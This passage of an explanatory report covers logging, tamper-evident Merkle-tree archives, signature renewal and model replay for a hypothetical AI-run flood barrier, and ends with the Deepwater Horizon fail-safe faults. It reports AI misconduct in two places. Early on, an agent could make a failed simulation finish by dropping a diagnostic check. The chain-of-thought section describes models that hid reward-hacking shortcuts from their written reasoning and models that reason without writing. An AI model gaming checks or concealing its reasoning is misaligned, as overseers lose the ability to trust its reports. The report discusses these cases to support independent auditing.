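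The AI should not be the only source of this record. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue failed physics simulations. The agent could get a simulation to finish by dropping a diagnostic check, which would also remove the evidence of the fault. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that audits it. At the hypothetical barrier, a separate recorder could copy the gauge readings and motor commands directly from the cables and measure the gate position with its own sensor. The AI would supply only what the recorder cannot get elsewhere, such as the AI's own estimates.

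### What the draft standards and the Singapore Consensus add

CEN's draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, gives examples of changes that can count as events, such as changes in sensor readings and other inputs, system performance, security status and data quality. An event can also be an expected change that does not happen. If the barrier's gates failed to move, a recorder that logged only movements would have no entry for the most dangerous minutes of the storm. The hypothetical record therefore needs a planned time for each action, so that the recorder can make an entry if that time passes and the gates are still open.

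*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists three triggers for logging in the other draft, ISO/IEC 24970: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. After an error, the log must also cover the response, including retries, fallbacks, notifications and recovery. The sample record falls short because it has no entry for what the AI did when the ship-traffic service did not reply.

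The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities for AI safety and has more than 100 contributors. Its companion report on AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes an auditability principle, under which authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. The report's list of things to log closely matches the sample record but adds *reasoning traces*, such as the plans an agent rejected and how information it looked up influenced it. Under a separate principle on identity and authority, organisations need a policy for agents that outlast the session in which a user authorised them. A 40-year barrier has the same problem on a larger scale, because the official who signed the AI's authority may have left decades ago. The sample record therefore includes an expiry date.

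In one example from a guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, the log for insulin delivery contains the patient's blood glucose before and after each dose, so a doctor can judge whether the dose worked. The equivalent for the barrier is the water level behind the gates in the hours after a closure, linked to the record of the decision. AESIA also suggests choosing which events to log by going through the measures in the risk plan and deciding whether the log should contain evidence of each one. This method is thorough, but it can miss events related to risks that the plan leaves out.

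### How much to keep

At one 200 kB record a minute, the hypothetical barrier produces

200 kB × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 105 GB a year,

or 4.2 TB in 40 years. That fits on one large hard disk, so the agency has no good reason to thin these records out to save space.

Over 40 years, video takes up 1,500 times as much space as the minute-by-minute records. Eight cameras at 5 megabits per second each produce a total of 5 megabytes per second, which is about 158 TB a year and 6.3 petabytes (6,300 TB) in 40 years. If the agency kept three copies in different places, it would need about 19 petabytes.

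The agency could instead keep a continuous summary and save full video only around events. The summary would be all the minute-by-minute records plus a still picture from each camera every ten minutes. The cameras would record into a 30-day buffer of about 13 TB, overwriting the oldest video. When an event occurred, the recorder would copy that day's video from the buffer into permanent storage. Without the buffer, the cameras would start recording only when the event occurred and would miss its causes.

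| What the hypothetical agency keeps | Per year | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| One full record a minute | 105 GB | 4.2 TB |
| One 200 kB picture per camera every ten minutes | 84 GB | 3.4 TB |
| Full video of 12 event days a year | 5.2 TB | 207 TB |
| Full video of one random hour a week | 0.9 TB | 37 TB |
| All of the above | 6.3 TB | 252 TB |
| For comparison, all video | 158 TB | 6,300 TB |

Events would include any gate movement, a sea level above a set mark, a disagreement between the two sets of gauges, activation or bypass of the protection channel, a human override, and a change of model or settings. The recorder should detect these events itself, because an AI that mistook a storm for calm weather would not report an event.

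This policy discards about 96% of the video, some of which may be important. The triggers cover only the events the designers thought of in 2029. If a hinge shuddered on calm days without setting off any of them, the full video would be deleted after a month, well before anyone had a reason to look at it. The agency can add a trigger after a near miss, and CEN's draft has a section on continually reassessing which events to log, but a new trigger cannot recover video that has already been deleted.

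The random hours help detect frequent faults. A fault visible in 1% of hours would appear in at least one sampled hour in about 41% of years, but a fault that lasted one hour a year would have a 0.6% chance of appearing in that year's sample.

An average over a minute may hide a two-second gauge dropout, so each minute-by-minute record should include the lowest and highest readings and the number of missing readings. Coarse records can also distort later estimates of how reliable the barrier is.

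### Why written reasoning is not a reliable account

If a language model runs the hypothetical barrier, the log may include the model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This text is useful evidence. If it mentions a ship near the gates at 02:08, investigators can check the radar data for one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that developers monitor this text for signs of an intention to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

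A model's written explanation may not match the calculation behind its decision. The model can use information without mentioning it, or give a reason that had little effect on the result.

Training can widen this gap. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). By then, someone relying on the reasoning would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts.

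Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. A person who read only the reasoning could have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was one small run, but it gives the hypothetical agency a good reason to forbid its supplier from penalising written reasoning, even if the aim is a tidier log.

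Written reasoning is also becoming less informative as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was for problems that would take about 6 minutes. A decision to close a gate may well be easier than that, so a model could make it without leaving any reasoning in the log.

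Newer models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they do so less reliably over tens of thousands of words. The institute's tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

Investigators can check a stated reason if they can replay the decision. Suppose the AI wrote that it closed the flood gates because of a forecast peak of 3.1 metres. The investigators can rerun the preserved model with the forecast lowered to 2.5 metres and everything else unchanged. If the model still closes the gates at the same minute, the forecast was probably not the deciding factor.

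An owner can also choose an AI that is easier to examine. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in AI capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A barrier owner may lose little by choosing a less capable model that is easier to examine, because setting gates from gauges and forecasts probably does not require the most capable language model.

### Who needs to see what

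Different people need different parts of the hypothetical barrier's records, and some need them much sooner than others.

| Reader | What they need | When | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Current readings, the AI's next planned action, alarms, state of the protection channel | Within seconds | Video and personal data they do not need for the job |
| Investigators | Complete records, the model, its settings and the original reasoning text | Within days of an accident | Nothing relevant, but they must keep secrets |
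| Regulators | Late closures, false trips, bypasses and version changes; full records on request | Yearly and after incidents | Names, unless they matter to the case |
| Affected people | A plain account of the event that harmed them, with times and water levels | Within weeks | Other people's data and security details |
| The public | Totals for closures, failures, false trips and hours of bypass | Yearly | Details that would help an attacker |

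Permission to read a record should not include permission to change or delete it. Under draft ISO/IEC 24970, as VDE summarises it, the owner's rules must determine who can read, change and delete records. Outsiders may have access only if they can store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them. A court or a public inquiry may have to keep its copy for much longer than a consultant, so the agency should not apply one deletion date to everyone.

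Logs can also help attackers, a danger Bengio and colleagues note in Google's guidance on agents. Someone who could see the hypothetical channel's bypasses as they happened would know when the town was least protected. If the agency publishes the yearly total afterwards, the public can still judge how well it runs the barrier.

The residents of the flooded streets may have the weakest claim to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, entitles people to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but it excludes the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III. The residents might have to rely on a public inquiry, a court or a freedom of information law. Bengio and colleagues also describe an OpenAI proposal for an "action ledger" in which users can check what an agent did for them. Such a ledger would suit a patient with an AI-controlled implant, but the residents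 don't use the barrier's AI, so the agency would need to publish an account for them.

Personal data make it harder to share records or keep them for decades. The hypothetical record identifies the operator as number 17, and the agency can keep the list of names separately under tighter control. This offers little protection if only three people work there, because anyone with an old shift rota can work out who was on duty. If the agency deletes the list after some years, it should at least keep the operator's role and training, which may matter more to an investigator than the name. Pointing the cameras at the gates and away from the footpath is better than blurring walkers' faces later.

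Trade secrets are a reason to limit access to some fields, but a supplier may try to claim that the whole log is secret. The water levels, gate movements and operators' orders are facts about the agency's own barrier. The model's internal workings may really be secret, and investigators could examine those in a secure room under a duty of confidentiality. The contract should specify which fields count as trade secrets before an accident gives the supplier a reason to argue. Article 21 of the AI Act requires providers to give authorities access to logs on a reasoned request, but only to logs the provider controls.

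A more serious problem arises if the supplier holds the only copy, because the company most likely to be blamed for the flood would then control the evidence. By 2054 it might also have gone out of business or deleted the log. The agency may never have had some of the material. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply from Google explains that the company had removed its models' raw reasoning from the interface that customers' programs use. Customers could get summaries, and an encrypted version to pass back to the model in later requests. A log made through such an interface would contain a summary of the raw reasoning, which was already an unreliable account.

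The hypothetical agency can avoid most of this by having the recorder write first to the agency's own storage at the barrier, then send the supplier a copy. The contract should also require the supplier to provide the original reasoning text. If the agency receives only a summary, it should treat that as weak evidence. Once a year, its staff could pick a past closure and try to reconstruct it without the supplier's help. Any question they couldn't answer would point to a missing field, which the agency could then add to future records.

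## Keeping records intact, readable and re-runnable for decades

Investigators of the hypothetical 2054 flood would have to open files up to 24 years old, check that nobody has altered them and, for some questions, rerun the old model. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't ensure the others are met. A log may be provably unaltered but stored on a tape that no working drive can read, or it may be readable but stored where anyone with the right password can easily rewrite it.

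### From single hashes to a Merkle tree

The sample record identified the model by its hash, and hashes can also protect the log. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one digit of a recorded water level changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different record with the same hash.

A hash stored next to its record gives little protection, because whoever changes the record can recalculate the hash. In a *hash chain*, the recorder hashes each new record, joins the result to the previous link of the chain, and hashes the pair to make the next link. Each link therefore depends on its own record and all earlier ones. If someone changes record 500, link 500 and all later links change, so anyone who kept a copy of one of those links can detect the tampering.

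Hash chains take a lot of work to check. To prove that the first record belongs to a chain of 21 million, the agency would have to supply the hash of every later record, about 670 MB in all, and the investigator would have to recalculate the whole chain.

A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. With eight records, the recorder builds it like this:

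1. It hashes each record, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78.
3. It does the same again, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes the last pair to get a single *root hash*, which depends on all eight records.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the agency supplies the record and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The investigator hashes record 3, then combines the result with h4 to get h34, h34 with h12 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678 to get the root. If this root matches one that someone saved earlier, record 3 is unchanged.

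Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. One record a minute for 40 years makes about 21 million records. Growing from one record to that many takes about 25 doublings, so a proof needs about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similarly short proof can show that the tree of 2054 contains the tree of 2053 unchanged, which means the agency has only added records since then.

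### What a matching root does not prove

Copies of the root have to be kept outside the agency, because otherwise an employee could change a record from 2041, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. The hypothetical agency could send its root every hour to the regulator, a university and another water authority. The root would not reveal the contents of the log to them. They should compare roots occasionally, in case the agency sends them different ones. An employee could still change records less than an hour old without trace, so the agency may want to send an extra root after every closure.

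A matching root also does not show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. The sample record contains two conflicting sea levels, so at least one is wrong, but the tree preserves both.

The tree also cannot show that nothing was left out before logging. A missing minute would be obvious because the recorder should write one record a minute. But if the AI's software never reported a tool call to the recorder, the tree would still be valid. The separate recorder helps more here than any hash because its readings, taken directly from the cables, would conflict with an omission by the AI.

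When tamper-evident records are hashed into a Merkle tree, the agency can delete a record containing personal data and keep its hash, and the proofs for all other records still work. However, if the deleted entry was one of three operators' names, anyone could hash all three names and see which one matched. Before hashing an entry that could be guessed this way, the recorder should therefore add a long random number to it, and the agency should delete that number along with the entry.

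### Why signatures expire and how to renew them

An outsider who receives a root needs to know that the agency sent it. The agency can attach a *digital signature*, which it calculates from the root with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A *timestamp authority*, a separate organisation, can sign the root together with the date and time, so that the agency cannot backdate it.

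A signature from 2030 may prove nothing by 2054, because by then a thief may have copied the private key or mathematicians may have found a way to calculate it from the public one. Anyone with the key can sign a false root and date it 2030, and the forgery will pass the same check as the original. This is one reason the certificates that link public keys to their owners expire.

In RFC 4998, *Evidence Record Syntax* (2007), Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch specify how an archive can get round this by timestamping its old timestamps while they are still trustworthy. At the hypothetical barrier, it could work as follows:

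1. In January 2030, an authority timestamps the root with signature algorithm A.
2. In 2034, experts expect A to weaken, but nobody can forge it yet. The archive hashes the old timestamp and has an authority timestamp the result with algorithm B.
3. In 2054, anyone can forge A, but B is still sound. The investigators check the second timestamp, which proves that the first one existed in 2034. Nobody could have forged it then, so the root really dates from 2030.

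The archive must repeat this before B weakens, and must also keep the certificates that investigators need to check each signature. A missed renewal is hard to make up for. If the archive renews a year after forgery becomes possible, the new timestamp shows only that the old one existed by then, and the old one might already have been a forgery. Outsiders' copies of the root would still be useful, because they do not rely on a signature alone.

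An archive can renew a timestamp without rereading its records, but it has to reread them all to replace the hash function. SHA-1, the standard hash function of 1995, lasted until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same hash. Before SHA-256 reaches that point, the archive would have to hash every record, together with its old timestamps, using a new function and have the result timestamped. At 250 MB per second, one machine would take under five hours to process the hypothetical barrier's 4.2 TB of minute-by-minute records, and about 12 days to process the full 252 TB, which includes the selected video. This is practical as long as the archive can still read everything it holds.

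### The timetable for RSA and elliptic curves

Most digital signatures in use today rely on RSA or elliptic curves, both of which a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody has built one. *Post-quantum* signatures rely on problems that even such a computer should not be able to solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final plan for the changeover, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026.

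NIST will deprecate the older methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Organisations may still use a deprecated method, but at their own risk. The deprecation applies to RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), so choosing a longer key does not extend the deadline. An executive order requires the most valuable and sensitive US federal systems to use post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031 (Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026).

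These dates do not bind a European flood agency, but its suppliers probably sell the same products to American customers. If the hypothetical barrier entered service in January 2030 with elliptic-curve signatures, those signatures would be deprecated after a year and disallowed after six. Starting with post-quantum signatures would make more sense. Owners of existing equipment have less time than the dates suggest, because adoption across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years, as NIST estimates. EconoTimes reports that government auditors examined three preparatory steps and found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out the three.

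### What happened to cryptography in 2026

In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, to the third round of its selection process (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). In July, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK. Finding it took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

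The next day the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack roughly halves the *block size*, which largely determines how much work it takes to recover a key. That work grows exponentially with block size, so an attack that previously took 2¹²⁸ steps, too many even for a well-funded attacker, would now take about 2⁶⁴, which such an attacker could conceivably carry out.

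Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, and NIST runs its competition partly to find such flaws before adoption, so in that sense the process worked. But HAWK had passed an expert evaluation two months earlier, so an archive should not assume from two years of successful review that a signature will remain secure for 40 years.

In November, Anthropic published results about the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a signature standard NIST had already adopted. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, found no practical danger. The new attack needs a large quantum computer and, at the sizes in use, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. The group's concern is long-term, because scaling up the standard would add much less security against quantum computers than experts had believed, and the group expects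 the attack to improve. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

In a separate disclosure on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the methods that secure internet traffic while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and are not new. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate danger to the public. Both companies will still move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

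The statement does not name the weakened methods. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from an advisory by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified larger keys. Hurst argues that owners need not settle this before acting. An archive whose timestamps use 256-bit curves can renew them now with a post-quantum signature, and will lose very little if the curves turn out to be sound.

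A 40-year plan that allows for just one replacement, from elliptic curves to ML-DSA, therefore looks too optimistic. RSA is some evidence to the contrary, since it dates from 1977 and will have lasted more than half a century by the time NIST disallows it, though its users have had to lengthen their keys several times. But for most of that period, nobody could use an AI model to search for attacks. The hypothetical agency would be safer if it expected several replacements and made each one easy, by storing the algorithm's name with every signature and keeping the signing software separate from the rest of the recorder. The software that moves the gates should not depend on the signing software at all, or an expired certificate could stop the gates from closing.

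CIRG recommends using the highest security level that an application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Doing both would take up very little of an archive's storage. Slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST list a signature at the highest ML-DSA level as 4,595 bytes, compared with 384 for a common RSA size. One ML-DSA signature of that size an hour for 40 years comes to about 1.6 GB. The agency could also sign each root with SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, whose security depends only on hash functions. Even the largest SLH-DSA signatures would add less than 18 GB over the same period.

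Hash functions are likely to remain usable for longer than signatures. Under the plan Regenscheid presented, NIST continues to approve its symmetric methods, which include SHA-256, if they offer at least 128 bits of security. The hypothetical barrier's Merkle tree may well outlast several of the signatures on its root.

### A public log lost to one wrong bit

Hashes can reveal an error without providing a way to correct it. Companies that issue security certificates for websites record them in public Merkle-tree logs, so that website owners can look for improperly issued certificates. The certificate company DigiCert regularly published a signed root for one such log, Yeti 2022, and independent monitors downloaded the entries and recalculated the root from them.

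On 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter calculated a root for the first 65,569,149 entries in a DigiCert Certificate Transparency log, and it did not match the published root. Cert Spotter's operator traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066 (Ayer, 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*). The certificate was intact, but its hash had changed by one bit before DigiCert calculated and signed the root. The two hashes, given in Andrew Ayer's message to the mailing list for these logs, differ in one of 44 characters. The probable cause was a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

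DigiCert could not repair the log. Finding a replacement entry that matched the wrong hash would have meant breaking SHA-256. Correcting the hash would have changed the root, and monitors treat a second signed root for the same number of entries as evidence of tampering. An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, had also returned entries that did not match its root, but its tree was correct, so the operator only had to return the right entries.

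Google Chrome stopped accepting new receipts from the Yeti 2022 log after 21 July (O'Brien, 2021, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*). Web users noticed nothing, because each certificate carries receipts from several logs. Seven earlier logs had also failed without harming users.

A flood barrier has no competitors' logs to fall back on, but the hypothetical agency can limit the damage by starting a new tree every year, so that one bad bit affects only that year's root. Two computers can also calculate each hash separately and compare results before anyone signs the root, which would probably have caught the Yeti error. The agency also needs a procedure for errors that still get through. It could add a signed entry that identifies the damaged record and gives the right and wrong hashes, and ask the outside holders of the root to confirm it. Unlike a browser, which has to accept or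 reject a log automatically, an inquiry can consider an explanation for one faulty record among half a million.

### Copies in separate hands

DigiCert replaced Yeti 2022 with another log, which was lost in September 2022. While staff were setting up new database servers, someone accidentally sent a delete command to all the servers, old and new. Rowley (2022) reported for DigiCert in *Yeti CT log database issue* that staff noticed at once, but the command had already finished. They recovered the smaller logs for 2024 and 2025 within hours, and all but five certificates from the 2023 log. The 2022 log was too big to recover, and Google's copy appeared to be somewhat out of date. DeBlasio (2022) then announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* that Chrome was retiring the logs for 2022 and 2023.

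The old and new servers were separate machines, but the same command acted on both, so this was a common-cause failure. Suppose the hypothetical agency keeps three copies of its log, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and replaces a lost copy before the next year begins. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million, or about 1 in 25,000 over 40 years. Now suppose that one administrator's account can delete all three, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone does so through misuse or by mistake. The chance of losing all three over 40 years rises to about 4%.

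At least one copy of the records should belong to another organisation, with its own staff and passwords, and another should be kept offline, where no command can reach it. If the records are for a flood barrier, one copy should also be kept well away from the river.

Staff also have to check the copies, because stored data can go bad unnoticed, like a dormant failure in a fail-safe. Makers of large hard disks typically quote up to one unreadable spot for every 10¹⁵ bits read. The hypothetical archive of 252 TB is about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so reading it once in full might turn up two bad spots. If staff read every copy once a year and compare the hashes, they can repair a bad spot from another copy, but if they wait 20 years, the same file may have gone bad in all three copies.

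### Media and formats

Most storage media will not last as long as the barrier, and those that might are likely to outlive the machines that read them.

| Medium | Life usually quoted | What is likely to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disk in use | About 5 years | Mechanical wear |
| Solid-state drive without power | As little as a few months to a year once heavily used | Loss of electric charge |
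| Magnetic tape | About 30 years | No working drive that reads it |
| Archival optical disc | 100 to 1,000 years | No working drive that reads it |

The longest lifespan estimates for storage media come from heating samples to speed up their ageing, since nobody has stored an optical disc for a century. A more immediate problem is finding a drive that can read old media. LTO, the main tape format for archives, went through ten generations between 2000 and 2025, and its drives have generally read only one or two generations back. An agency that stores a tape for 30 years will probably find that the tape is in good condition but that it has no drive to read it.

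Digital records can become unreadable when the equipment that reads them grows scarce. In 1986 the BBC issued the Domesday Project, a digital survey of life in Britain, on laser discs. By 2002 so few players were left that researchers at the universities of Leeds and Michigan built an *emulator*, a program that makes a modern computer behave like an old one, to show the material again.

The hypothetical agency should plan to copy everything to new media every five to ten years, or between four and eight times over the barrier's life. Copying can introduce errors. After its operators moved the database in December 2021, another certificate log, Oak 2022, gave some entries timestamps that were days or weeks too late. The operators reported this only the following March (Gable, 2022, *Oak 2022*). After each move, staff should recalculate the root from the new copy and compare it with the published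 root before they erase the old copy.

Plain text with a written description of each field will probably still be usable in 2070, but a supplier's proprietary database format may become unreadable once the supplier is gone. The description has to include details that seem obvious in 2030, such as the units, the time zone and the reference level for heights. A reading of 1.62 metres means little if surveyors have since revised the reference level and nobody knows which version the gauge used.

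Converting a file to a newer format changes its hash, so the agency should keep the original and log the conversion with both hashes. If the agency encrypts the archive, it needs to look after the keys as carefully as the records, because losing the only key has the same effect as deleting the files.

### What a replay needs

To replay a decision, the investigators need more than the log. They need the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and the program that runs it, with the right version of every software library. They also need the settings, the exact inputs and the recorded replies to its tool calls. If the model makes random choices, they need the *random seed*, the number from which the computer generates those choices. They also need the original type of computer or an emulator of it.

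Keeping every version of the model would take little storage. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 GB. If the hypothetical supplier delivered a new version every two years, the 20 versions would come to 4 TB, about as much as the minute-by-minute records. A specialised forecasting model would be far smaller.

Getting the same output from a re-run is harder, even with everything preserved. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

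A graphics processor running an AI model splits long sums into pieces and adds them in parallel. How it splits them can depend on the *batch*, the group of requests it handles together, so a request may get a slightly different result depending on what other users send at the same moment. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can change the decision when "close now" and "wait" are almost tied. A language model also writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each choice affects all the later ones.

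In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with random choices turned off, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 word fragments. At the next one, 992 continued one way and 8 another. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on how many requests were processed together, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a test with a smaller model, this change increased the time needed to produce 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42.

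Changing the hardware can have larger effects. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues turned off random choices in a reasoning model and varied the batch size and the type and number of graphics processors. The model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 word fragments. Investigators who replayed a 2032 decision on 2054 hardware could therefore see differences caused only by the change in hardware.

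The hypothetical barrier's decisions are easy to reproduce if its AI runs on the agency's own computer. The AI makes only one decision a minute, so it can process each one separately and do the arithmetic in a fixed order, even though this is slower. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the batch depends on other customers' requests, which the agency cannot record. In that case, the purchase contract should require arithmetic whose results do not depend on the batch.

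Once the original computer wears out, an emulator could replace it. Even if the emulator ran 10,000 times slower, it would reproduce a ten-second decision in about 28 hours, which is acceptable for an inquiry. But makers of graphics processors do not publish every detail of how their chips work, so someone would have to write and test the emulator while the original chips still worked. The agency could rerun a hundred past decisions every year and compare the results with the log. If the results stopped matching after a software update, staff would find out while the people who made the update could still explain it.

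### Who keeps the weights

If the supplier holds the weights, the agency depends on the supplier's promises to keep them. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This commitment goes further than the EU AI Act requires.

The company that made this commitment may not last 40 years. Its commitment to preserve weights does not require it to run them for a customer's investigators, or to keep the old software and hardware that exact replay requires. The commitment also does not cover a version that another supplier has adapted to set flood gates. Developers withdraw hosted models far sooner than anyone replaces a barrier, so a barrier owner who needs replay has to arrange for it in advance.

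An *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, avoids this problem because the agency can keep its own copy. For a closed model, the supplier could deposit the weights and software with an independent custodian, who would release them to investigators after an accident or if the supplier went out of business. The deposit should include a test decision with its expected output, so that missing files can be discovered before investigators need them.

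### Exact replay, statistical replay and reading the log

An *exact replay* reproduces the original output bit for bit. If that is impossible, investigators can do a *statistical replay*, running the preserved model many times to see how often it makes each decision. If the model's weights are gone, they can only read the log.

| Question about the hypothetical 2054 flood | Reading the log | Statistical replay | Exact replay |
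|---|---|---|---|
| What did the AI receive and order, and who intervened? | Yes, if the entries are true | Adds little | Adds little |
| Did the logged model really produce the logged output? | No | Only whether it is plausible | Yes, very strong evidence |
| Was the decision typical of this model? | Only by comparison with similar past cases | Yes, as a percentage | Not from a single run |
| Would a different gauge reading have changed it? | No | Yes, as a change in the percentage | Yes, for that one case |
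| Was it the right decision? | Only with outside evidence | Only with outside evidence | Only with outside evidence |

A reader can tell from the log that an operator held the closure at 02:06 and that the two sea gauges disagreed by 32 centimetres, but not whether the AI would have ordered the closure earlier, before the ship approached, if its gauge had been right.

The investigators could test this by first replaying the night with the readings as logged. If the outputs match the log exactly, they have the right model and settings. They could then raise every sea reading by 32 centimetres and see when the model orders the gates to close. If only statistical replay is possible, they might run each version 1,000 times. Suppose the model orders the closure before 02:00 in 30 runs with the logged readings (3%, give or take one percentage point) and in 900 runs with the corrected ones (90%,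 give or take two). That would be strong evidence that the gauge caused the delay, although nobody could say what the model would have done that night.

Either kind of replay becomes less certain the further it departs from what happened. With corrected readings, the model might send the forecasting service a query that it never sent in 2054, and the log would contain no reply. The operator might also have responded differently to an earlier order. The investigators can estimate both, but they should mark the point where the replay starts to rely on their assumptions instead of the record.

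## How fail-safes and recorders have failed in service

Real investigators have often had less evidence than those of the hypothetical 2054 flood, who had a complete log and a protection channel in service. Some fail-safes already had unnoticed faults when an emergency began, and some recorders stopped, erased the evidence or lost entries. These failures fall into several types, and a check that reveals one may miss another. The failure of the Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it is a separate type, because its fallback did what the designers intended.

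### Dormant faults on the Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, after oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well. A *blowout preventer*, a stack of devices for sealing the well, stood on the seabed below the rig. Its last resort was the *blind shear ram*, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drillpipe and close the hole. An automatic system called the deadman was meant to close the blades if the preventer lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. The explosion probably cut all three, but the well stayed open.

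The deadman had two control pods, blue and yellow, and either could close the blades alone. The US Chemical Safety Board found in its *Macondo Investigation Report* (2014) that both pods had dormant failures. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires falsely signalled that the rig's power and communications had gone. The pod therefore kept checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure, which drained its 27-volt battery some time before the accident.

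The yellow pod had a valve with two coils, so that one could open it if the other failed. Someone had wired the coils so that their magnetic fields opposed each other, and the valve would have stayed shut if both had worked. But a 9-volt battery that supplied one coil was probably too weak to work in the cold water, which left the other coil free to open the valve. In its summary, the CSB wrote that the two failures had "fortuitously cancelled each other out".

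The blades therefore probably closed that night, but the drillpipe had buckled and lay partly outside them. They punctured the pipe without cutting through it, and the oil flowed again. The CSB attributes the buckling to a pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe, created when the crew sealed the space around it with another ram minutes before the explosion. This is the CSB's most likely account, and others dispute parts of it. Transocean, which owned the rig, argued that the blue pod had worked and that its battery had drained afterwards.

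Testing each part separately could have revealed both wiring faults. Cameron, the preventer's maker, had a procedure for energising each coil alone and then both together, and the miswired valve would have stayed shut at the last step. Cameron also tested the deadman through each of its four electronic modules in turn. In that test, the blue pod's wiring would have made the deadman fire too early. The CSB found no record of a test on the faulty valve, which workers had probably rebuilt on the rig.

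A test of the whole deadman could have missed both faults, because one working pod is enough to close the blades. With fresh batteries, the system would have passed. The second pod was meant to make the system more reliable, but it also made faults in the first harder to notice. An industry standard published after the accident recommends testing the whole deadman, and the CSB warned in 2014 that preventers with the same faults could still go into service.

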